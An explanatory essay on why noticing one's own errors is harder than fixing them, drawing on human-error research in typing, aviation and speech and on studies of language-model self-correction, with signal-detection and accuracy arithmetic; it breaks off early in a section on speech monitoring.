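# Why finding one's own errors is harder than fixing them, in people and in language models

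## What it means to find an error and to fix one

Finding an error and fixing it are separate tasks, and a person can fail at the first while being able to do the second. Suppose a writer drafts an article on road accidents and types "casual" where the sentence needs "causal". The writer rereads the article every day for a week and misses the error each time. When a colleague points to the line, the writer fixes it in a second because they already knew the right word.

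Psychologists have studied the gap between finding errors and fixing them in typists, pilots, air traffic controllers and people making coffee. More recently, researchers have reported something like it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues concluded in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) that models were poor at finding a flaw in a line of reasoning but could repair it once they were given its location. Whether the gaps in people and in models have anything in common depends on what counts as finding an error and what counts as fixing one.

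### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), sorts errors into slips, lapses and mistakes, depending on how the action relates to the intention behind it. In a slip, the intention is right but the action doesn't match it, as when a writer means to type "causal" and types "casual". A lapse is a failure of memory, as when the writer means to add the source of a casualty figure after lunch and forgets. In a mistake, the action goes as intended but the plan or belief behind it is wrong, as when the writer calls a safety campaign "enervating", thinking the word means "energising".

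These errors differ in how easily writers can detect them on their own. Writers who compare the page with what they meant to write can catch "casual", because they meant a different word, but not "enervating", because that is the word they wanted. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, therefore conclude that people discover mistakes through the outcome, an external obstacle or another person. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation in 2014, calls mistakes "much harder to detect" than slips and lapses, and adds that even after a possible mistake has come to light, people may still argue about whether it was one. Lapses are hard to detect for a different reason, since an omission such as a missing footnote leaves nothing on the page to look at.

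### Detection, location and correction

Detection means realising that something is wrong, with or without knowing what or where. A bookkeeper who notices that her two columns differ by nine pounds has detected an error but may not know which entry caused it. Location means finding the place or step where the error first occurs. Correction means producing a right version. Researchers who study human error often use the term "identification", which means knowing which error it was, while those who study language models use "location".

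The natural order is to detect an error, locate it and then correct it, but people can stop after any stage or skip one. Someone may realise that an email went to the wrong person and be unable to recall it. In air traffic control, according to Bove's thesis *A human error* (2002), people often correct a problem before they know its exact cause, which emerges only when somebody listens to the radio recordings afterwards. In one Swedish incident described in the thesis, a controller meant to clear a flight to level 260 but said 270. The pilot correctly read back the wrong number, and neither the controller nor a colleague reacted, although one more sentence on the radio would have corrected the error.

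Fixing an error can be harder than finding it. SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in an aviation-safety reference work, gives rough averages for how often people detect their own errors and how often they both detect and correct them. The figures are 86% and about 70% for slips and lapses in routine work, 73% and about 50% for mistakes in applying a familiar rule, and 70% and about 25% for mistakes in unfamiliar situations, where no ready-made rule fits. People therefore correct roughly 81%, 68% and 36% of the errors they detect. The averages cover wide ranges (50% to 80% detected in the unfamiliar case), but correction clearly becomes less likely as the work becomes less routine. A wrong letter is unusually easy to fix, whereas someone who sees that a plan has failed in a new situation may have no better plan.

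### How a language model writes and revises

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. This basic procedure never changes a token already written. A model revises by writing more, such as a remark that the last line was wrong or a second version produced with the first still in its input. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model uses no outside information.

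A chain of reasoning, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model writes on the way to an answer. Developers train reasoning models to produce long chains before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, illustrates the difference between models with and without reasoning using a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube", then interpreted every line of the riddle to fit that answer, even suggesting that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model first wrote out three candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean.

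A reasoning model may find and fix some of its errors before it answers, so a study of the errors in its answers covers only those that got past its own checking.

### Hits and false alarms

Reason lists two errors that checkers make, which are missing a defect that is there and reporting one that is not. A study that counts only misses can make a careless checker look excellent, because a checker who flags everything misses nothing. A study therefore needs two rates. The hit rate, h, is the share of wrong items that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct items that the checker flags.

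Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on uncertain evidence, turns these rates into two quantities that plain accuracy runs together, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. The theory supposes that every item gives the checker some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong items give more on average, but the two groups overlap. The checker flags whatever lies above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means reluctance to flag. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, are a standard reference for the calculations, which in the simplest case, with two normal distributions of equal spread, are:

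d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ · [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. In a hypothetical example, two checkers each examine the same 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong and 800 are right.

| Checker | Wrong answers flagged (of 200) | Right answers flagged (of 800) | h | f | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
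| Reluctant | 64 | 16 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Suspicious | 157 | 171 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The suspicious checker catches more than twice as many errors as the reluctant one, but both are equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones. They differ only in where they set the cut-off for flagging an answer. Plain accuracy is a poor guide here. The reluctant checker judges 848 answers correctly and the suspicious one 786, which is fewer than the 800 a checker would get by never flagging anything.

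### The arithmetic of self-correction

Whether checking pays depends on what happens to an answer after the flag goes up. Let p be the producer's starting accuracy. Among right answers, a share p of the total, the checker flags a fraction f, and revision spoils a fraction b of those, which costs p·f·b. Among wrong answers, a share 1 − p, the checker flags a fraction h, and revision repairs a fraction c_fix of those (no relation to the criterion c). Answers without a flag stay as they are. So:

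new accuracy = p − p·f·b + (1 − p)·h·c_fix

If p = 0.8, c_fix = 0.35 and b = 0.5, the reluctant checker (h = 0.32, f = 0.02) repairs about 22 of every 1,000 answers and spoils 8, which raises accuracy from 80% to 81.4%. The suspicious checker has the same sensitivity and skill at revision and differs only in its criterion, but it repairs about 55 answers and spoils about 86, which lowers accuracy to 76.9%.

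The formula also defines what it means for one stage to be the bottleneck. If the reluctant checker had perfect detection (h = 1, f = 0) and its correction stayed the same, it would flag all 200 wrong answers and repair 35% of them, and accuracy would reach 87%. If it had perfect correction instead (c_fix = 1, b = 0) and its detection stayed the same, accuracy would reach 86.4%. The two stages therefore limit accuracy about equally, even though the checker misses two errors in three. Perfect detection adds (1 − p)·c_fix to the initial accuracy p, and perfect correction adds (1 − p)·h, so detection is the bottleneck when h is smaller than c_fix. A low hit rate alone is not enough to show this. The writer with the wrong word is an extreme case of a detection bottleneck, with h near zero and c_fix near one. In SKYbrary's averages for unfamiliar situations, h is 0.70 and c_fix is 0.36, so correction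 is the bottleneck.

Starting accuracy also matters, because a more accurate producer has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. With the reluctant checker's rates, review leaves accuracy unchanged when p is about 0.92 and lowers it by about 0.4 percentage points when the producer starts at 95%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, published an equivalent formula and measured its terms on eleven models. Their "confidence level" is the share of right answers that survive review, which corresponds to 1 − f·b, and their "critique score" is the share of wrong answers that review turns right, which corresponds to h·c_fix. On a set of grade-school maths problems, self-correction raised the accuracy of the smaller Llama 3 8B from 71.0% to 78.1% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 93.6% to 92.1%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers, while Llama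 kept 91.7%. If Llama's two rates had applied to GPT-4 Turbo's answers, accuracy would have fallen further, to about 89%. GPT-4 Turbo's drop therefore doesn't by itself show a defect in how it revised. These percentages from 2024 models are dated, but the arithmetic still applies.

Yang and colleagues also changed the wording of the request. A prompt that stressed confidence raised Llama 3 8B's average confidence level over three test sets from 90.9% to 96.2% and halved its critique score, from 29.3% to 14.6%. A prompt that asked for criticism raised the critique score to 48.7% and lowered the confidence level to 67.8%. These results would fit a change in the model's criterion with little change in its sensitivity, but the two scores can't confirm this because each combines flagging with revising.

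Repeating the review does not remove these limits. In the model of *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), each round uses only the latest answer, and the chance of a right answer on a given question converges to a ceiling. This ceiling is the critique score divided by the sum of that score and the chance of changing a right answer to a wrong one. If every question had the invented rates above, the ceiling would be 0.112 / (0.112 + 0.01), or about 92%. This is the same as the break-even accuracy because repairs and losses cancel at that point.

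The formula assumes that an error must be detected before it can be corrected, which is doubtful. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models whether their wrong answers to maths problems were correct and, in a separate prompt, told them to check and correct those answers. Claude 3 Haiku flagged 15 of its 148 wrong answers and repaired 43, so at least 28 of the repairs were to answers it had not flagged. Li suggests that some models repair errors by accident, by solving the problem again without noticing a mistake. This seems the most likely explanation, and it means that a rise in accuracy after review is weak evidence of error detection. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern, flagging 137 of its 168 wrong answers and repairing 45. Li put the detection question only to wrong answers, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been better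 at detecting errors, or it may have been readier to call any answer wrong.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The writer's case compares how well the same person corrects the same error with and without being told where it is. The comparison is the same whether the error is the person's own or someone else's. Researchers can test a model this way by giving it the error's location and seeing whether correction improves. Tyen and colleagues found that it did, though in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), marking the suspect passages raised GPT-4o mini's correction rate only from 16.9% to 19.9%.

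When researchers compare how a checker handles its own errors and another's, they are measuring the effect of authorship. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) builds on Tsui's (2025) finding that models correct an error labelled as a user's or a tool's but fail to correct the identical error in their own output. A checker that is poor at finding errors everywhere might not show this difference, while one that finds most errors in other people's work could still have a blind spot for its own.

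Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than producing one. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only one multiplication to confirm that 83 and 97 do. This advantage can vanish when checking a worked solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) starts from the finding that models that score very well on maths problems struggle to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution. To find that step, a checker has to follow the student's method, which may be very different from the checker's own, and decide whether each line follows from the ones before it. Solving the problem again from scratch shows that the student's final answer is wrong, but not which line introduced the error.

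## How people come to notice their own errors

People who check their own calculations often notice an error because a number looks wrong. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, asked ten people to think aloud while solving two statistics problems and asked another ten to check each step after finishing it. The participants detected 25 of their 56 errors as they worked, and about half of those they detected were computational errors. Calculations that gave extreme values alerted them most often.

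### Four kinds of checking

Blavier and colleagues list four kinds of checking episode from this work. Suppose a student is working out the average height of a class. In an affirmative evaluation, the student gets 171 cm and accepts it after comparing it with what they expected. In a standard check, the student adds up the column again even though nothing looks wrong. In a direct error hypothesis, the student gets 17.1 cm and immediately suspects a misplaced decimal point. In an error suspicion, the student gets 214 cm and finds it strange, but doesn't know what went wrong.

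People can miss an error during an affirmative evaluation. A student who gets an average of 171 cm when the true average is 168 cm finds the answer just as plausible and moves on. The other three kinds of episode can all expose an error. In *A human error*, Bove treats the standard check as planned and the other two as spontaneous. Training and instructions can make people check more often, whereas spontaneous detection depends more on how easily people can see and judge the current state of their work.

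Allwood followed this up in 1984 with sixteen people, who again thought aloud while working on two statistics problems. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reports that they detected 69% of their errors. They caught 87% of execution errors, which are roughly slips, such as adding two numbers wrongly, but only 52% of the errors in which they had chosen the wrong method.

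The solvers also noticed these errors in different ways. Direct error hypotheses, in which the solver had a specific error in mind straight away, exposed 64% of the execution errors but 23% of the method errors. Error suspicions, which began with a vague sense that something was off, exposed 22% and 26%. Standard checks exposed just 2% and 5%, though this may only mean that people seldom made them.

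### Catching an error in the act

Allwood's categories describe what a person does when they notice an error, but not what information revealed the error or what the person compared that information with. Sellen investigated those two questions in a diary study of everyday life. *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) describes the detection modes identified from nearly 600 errors.

In diary research that Sellen described in 1990, 75 people recorded their errors during the day and how they had noticed them. Alexander reports that people noticed 39.5% of the errors from the outcome and 11.2% from the action itself. They noticed another 7.6% through a limiting function, meaning a constraint in the world that blocks further action, and 15.6% only when another person stepped in. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen set aside because people seemed to detect them by a fundamentally different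 process.

These figures are shares of the errors recorded in the diaries and don't measure how well each mode works. People can't record errors they never noticed, so a diary can't show how many errors went unnoticed. It may also undercount errors that people catch and fix within a second, since they can easily forget these before writing them down.

In action-based detection, a person notices the error from the sight, sound or feel of the action. A typist can sense a wrong keystroke without looking at the screen. Someone who means to make coffee may notice themselves putting a tea bag in the cup. According to Sellen, their attention has wandered and a well-practised routine has taken over. They notice the error when their attention returns to what they meant to do.

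Action-based detection requires a correct intention, some feedback from the action and enough attention to compare the two. An onlooker usually doesn't know what the person intended. Making tea is sensible in itself, so only the person who wanted coffee can tell that it is an error. Action-based detection also fails for mistakes, because the action goes as intended.

### Noticing an error from its result

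People notice some errors only from their results. A cook who picks up the salt instead of the sugar may not notice until the first mouthful. Sellen's conditions for this outcome-based detection are demanding. The person must have some expectation about the result, the result must be perceptible, and the person must be paying enough attention to notice it. They must also connect the surprise with something they did.

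That last condition can fail even when the result is visible. Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study by Barker in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who, by Alexander's account, were unaware of any of them. When patients developed complications from the wrong medication, staff attributed them to the illness, a reaction to the drug or a failure to respond to treatment. Barker estimated that about 51,000 such errors occurred in a year in which staff filed 36 reports, though some of that gap may come from nurses who noticed an error and didn't report it.

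People can also miss an error when the result partly matches what they expected. Van Eekhout studied 36 marine engineers, who together made 86 errors while dealing with faults in a simulated supertanker control room. According to Alexander, operators sometimes miss errors this way because they carry on with the evidence that fits their expectations and don't look for evidence that doesn't.

People can also detect an error by recognising it as one they tend to make. Every January, many people write the previous year on forms and letters. Someone who knows they do this can check the date after writing it. This method doesn't require surprise, but it only works for errors the person has learned to expect.

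Comparing results with expectations better explains how people notice slips than how they notice mistakes, because a person with a wrong plan may also have wrong expectations. Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*, therefore argue that a result can remind a person of something they know that shows the result is wrong. Suppose a host plans a steak dinner, cooks it well and puts a plate in front of each guest. Everything has gone as expected, but then the host sees one guest's face and remembers that this guest is vegetarian.

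The host knew this all along, and could have cooked something else if anyone had mentioned it that morning. Rizzo and colleagues stress that people don't always think of what they know when they need it. This could explain why someone might miss an error that they could easily fix. Once the error is pointed out, they only have to recall what they know about a problem they are already looking at, whereas to detect it alone, they need that knowledge to come to mind while they are still thinking about something else.

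### Obstacles and other people

A person whose key won't turn knows that something is wrong, even if they had no doubts about the key. This is detection through a limiting function. It doesn't depend on the person having a correct intention or any expectation, because the physical world prevents the action. But it only catches errors that happen to be blocked. An email program may block a message with no address, for example, but it will send one to the wrong address.

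An obstacle may also leave the person with little idea of where the error is. Rizzo and colleagues point out that when a program can't interpret a command, its error message usually mentions only the first item that doesn't fit. For a program that scheduled production at a steelworks, they designed a message with a button labelled "Since...". The message was enough to show users that there was an error, and clicking the button helped them locate it by opening a second message that covered every invalid part of the command, including conflicts with their earlier choices.

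When none of this works, another person may notice the error. Bove describes an experiment in which Wioland and Doireau (1995) showed pilots a film of a routine commuter flight and asked them to spot the crew's errors. The pilots detected few errors, mostly mistakes and only a small number of slips. Blavier and colleagues report a similar result from Doireau and colleagues (1997), whose observers detected 30% of errors. Observers did better if they were experts and if they were watching as the error happened.

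Blavier and colleagues present this as an exception to the usual finding that slips are easier to detect than mistakes. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the usual one is about people detecting their own errors. The crew knew what they meant to do, which helped them detect slips, while the observers had to judge the crew's actions by what a good pilot would do, which helped them detect mistakes. A second person is therefore most useful for catching the errors that the person who made them is least likely to notice, even if the second person misses many others.

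### Detecting slips and detecting mistakes

In SKYbrary's averages, given earlier, people detect a larger share of slips and lapses than of rule-based mistakes (made when applying a familiar rule) or knowledge-based mistakes (made in an unfamiliar situation). SKYbrary also estimates that slips and lapses make up 61% of all errors, rule-based mistakes 27% and knowledge-based mistakes 11%. If the two sets of figures apply to the same errors, then out of every 100 errors people miss about nine slips and lapses, seven rule-based mistakes and three knowledge-based mistakes. Slips and lapses would be the largest group of missed errors, despite being the easiest to detect, because they are so common.

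Rizzo and colleagues measured detection by error type in 1987, in a study that Alexander summarises. Sixteen people thought aloud while they searched a database over four sessions. In one condition the task varied in complexity, and in the other people looked for a different item each time, but always in the same record. The participants made 1,277 errors and detected 1,097, or 86%.

| Condition | Type of error | Direct error hypothesis | Error suspicion | Standard check | Undetected |
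|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying complexity | Slips and lapses | 72% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| Varying complexity | Rule-based mistakes | 42% | 35% | 9% | 14% |
| Varying complexity | Knowledge-based mistakes | 15% | 57% | 10% | 18% |
| Same record | Slips and lapses | 82% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Same record | Rule-based mistakes | 82% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Same record | Knowledge-based mistakes | 29% | 37% | 2% | 32% |

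These are Alexander's figures, and not every row adds up to 100%. They only partly support the idea that mistakes are harder to detect. When complexity varied, people missed nearly the same share of each type of error. When they searched the same record, they missed knowledge-based mistakes about six times as often as slips and lapses, but they missed rule-based mistakes hardly more often.

The way people noticed their errors was more consistent. In both conditions, they caught most slips by forming a direct hypothesis, and they most often caught knowledge-based mistakes by first becoming suspicious of a result. This suggests that detecting a mistake depends heavily on how soon a result reveals it. A database search returns something within moments, so people may notice a bad plan quickly. Allwood's solvers could finish a calculation with the wrong method and get a reasonable-looking number,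 and they caught only about half of their method errors.

Mistakes in diagnosis can be especially hard to detect, because a person who has settled on an explanation may interpret new evidence to fit it, which is known as fixation. Blavier and colleagues cite Woods (1984), who studied power plant operators and found that they could easily detect their own errors of execution but needed an outsider with a fresh view to detect their errors of diagnosis.

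Bove describes a case from British air traffic control in which a controller took some time to accept a problem that a colleague had pointed out. She had told a Boeing 767 flying at level 280 to "maintain" level 310. The pilot began to climb, which put the aircraft in direct conflict with a Boeing 747 at that level. The colleague saw the climb on the radar and tried to alert the controller. She replied that the 767 was not on her frequency, although she had just spoken to its pilot and ticked off its call sign on the paper strip in front of her. The colleague and the chief controller had to try several times before she told the aircraft to turn away.

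A newcomer doesn't have to overcome an earlier interpretation. Cooper and colleagues (1982), whose work Bove also describes, studied what happened when one anaesthetist relieved another during an operation. The handovers helped more often than they did harm, even though a new anaesthetist needs time to understand the case and may not receive all the information about the patient. The relieving anaesthetist played an important part in discovering errors or their causes.

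### Why omissions are hard to see

A person who leaves something out has no action to monitor and often no surprising result to notice. Allwood's study suggests that people often miss such errors. In Alexander's breakdown, execution and method errors made up 83% of the errors, and skipped steps made up 9%. If these are shares of all the errors, the overall detection rate of 69% implies that solvers caught only about a quarter of the remaining 17%, more than half of which were skipped steps.

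To notice an omission, a person usually has to remember what they intended to do. In Sellen's diaries, people remembered because something around them reminded them, a goal was still unmet, a related thought led them to it, or they reviewed the day. Bove retells an example from Rizzo and colleagues of a woman who left her book in a pub and remembered it because her bag felt lighter than usual. With a heavier bag, she might not have noticed until she wanted to read.

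Sometimes the person remembers the intention but wrongly believes they have carried it out. Blavier and colleagues discuss research by Koriat and colleagues (1990) on how people keep track of what they have done. People can confuse doing something with having imagined doing it, so Koriat and colleagues suggest that omissions may be more likely when someone has thought about an action and planned it in detail. To check whether they did something, people tend to look for its result instead of searching their memory, for example by tasting the coffee to find out whether they added sugar. This is sensible, but it can't help when the action leaves no trace.

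Pilots also have difficulty noticing their own errors. Alexander analysed 245 incident reports from commercial passenger flights and found that most of the errors were lapses and mistakes, with relatively few slips. In most cases an air traffic controller had to intervene. The pilots and controllers who noticed lapses mostly did so incidentally, during routine checks of the aircraft's settings and performance. Detection rates can't be calculated from the reports, because people are unlikely to report an error that they catch and correct at once. That would also help to explain why the reports included so few slips.

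Since an omission may produce no cue, people sometimes arrange one in advance. A controller interviewed for Bove's thesis was working alone one night when two phone calls distracted him, and he forgot to turn a small aircraft towards the runway. He realised only when the pilot called to ask about the turn. On quiet shifts he now asks pilots to report at set distances, so that their calls will remind him of any aircraft he has forgotten.

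### Whether people find errors less well than they fix them

There is little direct evidence that finding errors is generally harder than fixing them. Most of the studies above measured how many errors people detected, but not how many of the missed errors they could have corrected. ATSB's *error management training study*, an Australian report based on interviews with pilots, includes the expectation that crews should have few problems responding to an error once they have detected it, but this is an opinion rather than a measured result.

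The available numbers conflict on whether people are worse at detecting their errors or correcting them. Blavier and colleagues cite a finding by Doireau and colleagues (1997) that people recover from about 90% of the errors they detect themselves. This is higher than most of the detection rates above, but it comes from a different task. In SKYbrary's averages, correction is the weaker stage, especially in unfamiliar situations. Time may explain part of the difference, since a student can redo a sum at any point, while a pilot may notice an error too late to undo it.

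Another problem is that both sets of figures cover correction only for errors that people detected. Those errors may have been easier or harder to fix than the ones people missed. A proper comparison would point out to people each error they had missed and count how many they could then fix.

In Allwood and Montgomery's experiment, instructions to check each step led participants to eliminate nine errors. Nobody told them where the errors were, so they already had the knowledge they needed to eliminate these nine and lacked only a reason to look. Nine is a small number, however, and some participants may have removed an error by redoing the step without noticing what was wrong.

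Research on how people revise their writing more clearly separates finding errors from fixing them. In the early 1980s, Bartlett asked schoolchildren to revise their own texts and texts by others. The children missed most of the unclear references in their own writing, such as a "he" that could mean either of two boys, but found many more in other people's. This shows that detection can depend on who wrote the text, though not how well the children could have corrected the references they missed.

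A few years later, Hayes, Flower and their colleagues studied adults and scored their ability to detect a fault separately from their ability to diagnose it. Experienced writers were better than students at both. Writers could notice that a sentence was bad without being able to explain why, and some then rewrote the sentence from scratch.

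## Checking an action against the intention behind it

The usual explanation for action-based detection, such as a typist sensing a wrong keystroke, is that the brain has a comparator. This process compares what a person does with what they meant to do and signals an error when the two differ.

### How the comparison works

Suppose a writer means to type "causal". The brain turns this intention into a plan of six keystrokes and sends commands to the fingers. It also forms an expectation of how the right keystrokes will feel and what they will put on the screen. As the fingers move, the writer feels the keys and sees the letters. The writer carries on typing if these sensations match the expectation, and a mismatch serves as the error signal.

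*A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (Nozari, 2020) describes DIVA, a detailed model of this process for speech. When a speaker starts a word, the model activates a stored motor program together with the expected sound and feel of saying the word. It then compares these expectations with the actual sound and feel. A further step translates any difference into a movement, because a speaker who hears a vowel come out wrong has to fix it with the tongue and jaw.

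People can compare an action with what they intended at more than one level. A typist's misplaced finger conflicts with the plan for typing the word. Someone who mistakenly makes tea instead of coffee may perform every movement correctly, so checking each movement against its plan finds no error. They can find the error only by comparing what they are doing with their intention to have coffee.

The comparator gives no signal for a mistake such as writing "enervating" to mean "energising", because the writer typed the word they intended. Checking the keystrokes more carefully would not help. The word does conflict with the writer's broader intention, to praise the safety campaign, but the writer would have to know what "enervating" means to notice the conflict.

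Detecting a slip by comparing the action with the intention requires a representation of the right action, so whatever detects the error already has most of the correction. If people catch slips this way, they should be able to fix them almost as soon as they notice them.

### Corrections that come faster than ordinary responses

Experiments on choice reactions support this prediction. In these experiments, a person sees one of several signals and presses the matching key as quickly as possible. Rabbitt (1966) used one task with four choices and two with ten. Key presses that corrected an error were 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than equivalent correct responses. The errors were also faster than correct responses by the same amount, which suggests that people sometimes pressed a key before they had finished processing the signal.

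People in a four-choice task can also correct their errors accurately without being told they have made one. Fixing an error is easier than reporting it in this task, as people are faster and more accurate when they press the key they should have pressed than when they press a single key that signals any error.

Rabbitt and Phillips (1967), in *Error-detection and correction latencies as a function of S-R compatibility*, made the task harder by changing how signals corresponded to keys. This slowed people's ordinary correct responses but didn't change how long they took to correct errors. Apparently, they had already worked out which key the signal required by the time they corrected an error. Later work by Rabbitt and colleagues suggests the same. After an error, people responded less accurately to the next signal, but they weren't slow if it called for the response they should have made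 the time before.

Some corrections start before the error is complete. Blavier and colleagues describe recordings of arm muscles in which the muscle for the wrong response contracts, too weakly to produce that response, before the correct response follows. In several studies, participants made ten times as many of these "error sketches" as actual errors.

A comparator could explain these results, but they could also occur if the wrong and right responses were both under way and the wrong one finished first. The correction would then happen without anything detecting the error. The tasks also make correction easy, because there are only a handful of possible answers and the person knows the rule for choosing between them.

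### What typists' fingers register and what typists report

To separate the errors typists make from the errors they see, Logan and Crump (2010) had skilled typists type words on a computer that secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. When typists reported on their own accuracy, they took credit for words the computer had corrected and blame for errors it had inserted. But they slowed down after their own errors, including those the computer had corrected, and not after the inserted ones.

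Logan and Crump concluded that typists detect errors in two ways, one based on their keystrokes and the other on the appearance of the screen. When the computer corrected an error, the typist's keystrokes conflicted with the planned ones, but the screen showed the intended word, and typists' explicit reports matched what was on the screen. Slowing down is an indirect measure, however. It shows that the typist's brain registered something unusual about the keystroke, but not that it compared the keystroke with a plan.

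*Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* describes a speech version of this experiment, in which people say one word and hear their own voice say another. On the comparator account, speakers should notice such a large mismatch and attribute it to an outside source. But Lind and colleagues (2015) reported that speakers believed they had said what they heard. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which speakers hold a definite intention and check their speech against it. People may partly work out what they meant from what they hear themselves say.

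Typists can catch many errors without seeing what they typed. In *Using Signal Detection Theory to Investigate the Role of Visual Information* (Pinet and Nozari, 2020), 42 people heard words, had 1.8 seconds to type each one, and then said whether they had made an error. They reported 69% of their errors when the letters appeared as usual and 54% when the screen stayed blank. Their sensitivity, d′, fell from 2.9 to 2.1, while their criterion for reporting an error hardly changed. In a second experiment, showing a row of dots, like those that hide a password, raised the share of reported errors only from 55% to 57%, so seeing which letters one has typed helps most.

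Hiding the letters had a much larger effect on correction. Typists tried to correct 28% of their errors when they could see the letters and 8% when they couldn't. Sensitivity fell here too, but the criterion also rose from 1.7 to 2.2, which means that typists became more reluctant to press the backspace key. Pinet and Nozari's explanation is that a needless correction takes time and effort, whereas a wrong answer to a question has little consequence. In both conditions, typists didn't try to fix many of the errors they were aware of, probably in part because of the short deadline.

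People also sometimes correct an error and then say they made none. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, analysed 14,841 typing errors from two similar studies. In the first, typists used the backspace key on 900 of the words that contained errors, but after 173 of these (19%) they said they had made no error. To rule out misunderstandings and wrong key presses in the answers, the researchers then had typists type out "yes" or "no", and separately asked anyone who had used the backspace whether they had tried to correct something. Typists still denied making an error after 394 of 3,817 attempted corrections (10%), and for 61% of those they also denied having tried to correct anything.

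Typists who corrected an error without reporting it might have noticed it and forgotten it a second later. Pinet and Nozari argue against this because people usually remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, yet unreported corrections were, if anything, most common at the beginnings and ends of words. This assumes that people forget a keystroke the way they forget an item in a list, which may be wrong. The timing is better evidence against forgetting. Typists entered the replacement letter after 164 milliseconds in unreported corrections and 182 in reported ones, and there was no reliable difference between the two in typing speed before or after the repair. Pinet and Nozari suggest that when only one other letter is a serious candidate, the typist swaps it in before attending to the error.

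### Two brain signals that follow an error

Electrodes on the scalp pick up two brain signals after an error, and these could correspond to the different kinds of detection. The error-related negativity, or ERN, is a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the head that peaks about 50 milliseconds after a wrong response. The error positivity, or Pe, is a rise in voltage further back on the head, roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the response.

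Researchers first thought the ERN was the comparator's mismatch signal. Blavier and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it marks detection itself. It also appears after some correct responses, and it shrinks when experimenters tell people to favour speed over accuracy, as if people were checking less strictly. Signs of a corrective movement can also begin before the ERN, so the ERN can't trigger every correction. The Pe doesn't appear after errors that people start to make but correct in time.

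For years, the standard view was that the ERN followed every error and the Pe followed only errors that people noticed. *Error awareness and the insula* traces this view to early experiments, including some in which people had to look away from a target that suddenly appeared. Later experiments, some using degraded or masked images, found a smaller ERN when people were less likely to notice their error. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, cites a review by Wessel which concluded that few, if any, of the studies finding no link between the ERN and awareness had enough statistical power to rule one out.

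Nozari replies that errors people don't notice still produce an ERN, even if it is smaller, and that the Pe differs clearly between noticed and unnoticed errors on the same trials where the ERN barely differs. Low statistical power can't easily explain that contrast. A link between the ERN and awareness also wouldn't show that awareness produces the ERN, since a stronger early signal might make a person more likely to notice the error.

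*Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can notice an error when they have no right answer to compare it with. Participants pressed one of three keys to identify a letter in the middle of a row. The letters on either side, called flankers, always belonged to a different key, so participants knew that responding to the flankers was an error. In a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter. Participants who pressed the flankers' key in these trials could know that the response was wrong, but could not know which of the other two keys was right.

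The main analysis covers the 21 of 33 participants who reported more than 40% of these errors. They reported 82%, about the same as the 84% they reported when the middle letter was visible. The reported errors produced a Pe of normal size (2.4 microvolts, against 2.8 with a visible letter) but no measurable ERN (0.1 microvolts, against about 1.3). The evidence that the ERN was absent is weaker than the evidence that the Pe was present. When the middle letter was visible for only 133 milliseconds, the ERN was already small and didn't differ reliably from the ERN in the trials with no letter. A small but significant negativity also appears if the correct responses used as the baseline come from trials in which the letter stayed visible for longer.

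The ERN result is unclear, but people can clearly detect an error by applying a rule, without having the correct answer. Steinhauser and Yeung (2012), in *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, proposed that people become aware of an error once the evidence for it reaches a criterion, and that the size of the Pe reflects this evidence. On that view, a mismatch with the intended action is one kind of evidence among several. Research on brain damage also separates early monitoring from awareness. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* reports that people with damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, had impaired rapid monitoring but could still signal their errors.

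### How speakers catch the wrong word

Speakers often break off within 100 to 150 milliseconds of starting a wrong word. As Roelofs points out, this is too soon for them to have heard the error and reacted to it. Speakers also catch errors when loud noise drowns out their voice. So they must have some way to check words internally, but researchers disagree about what it is.

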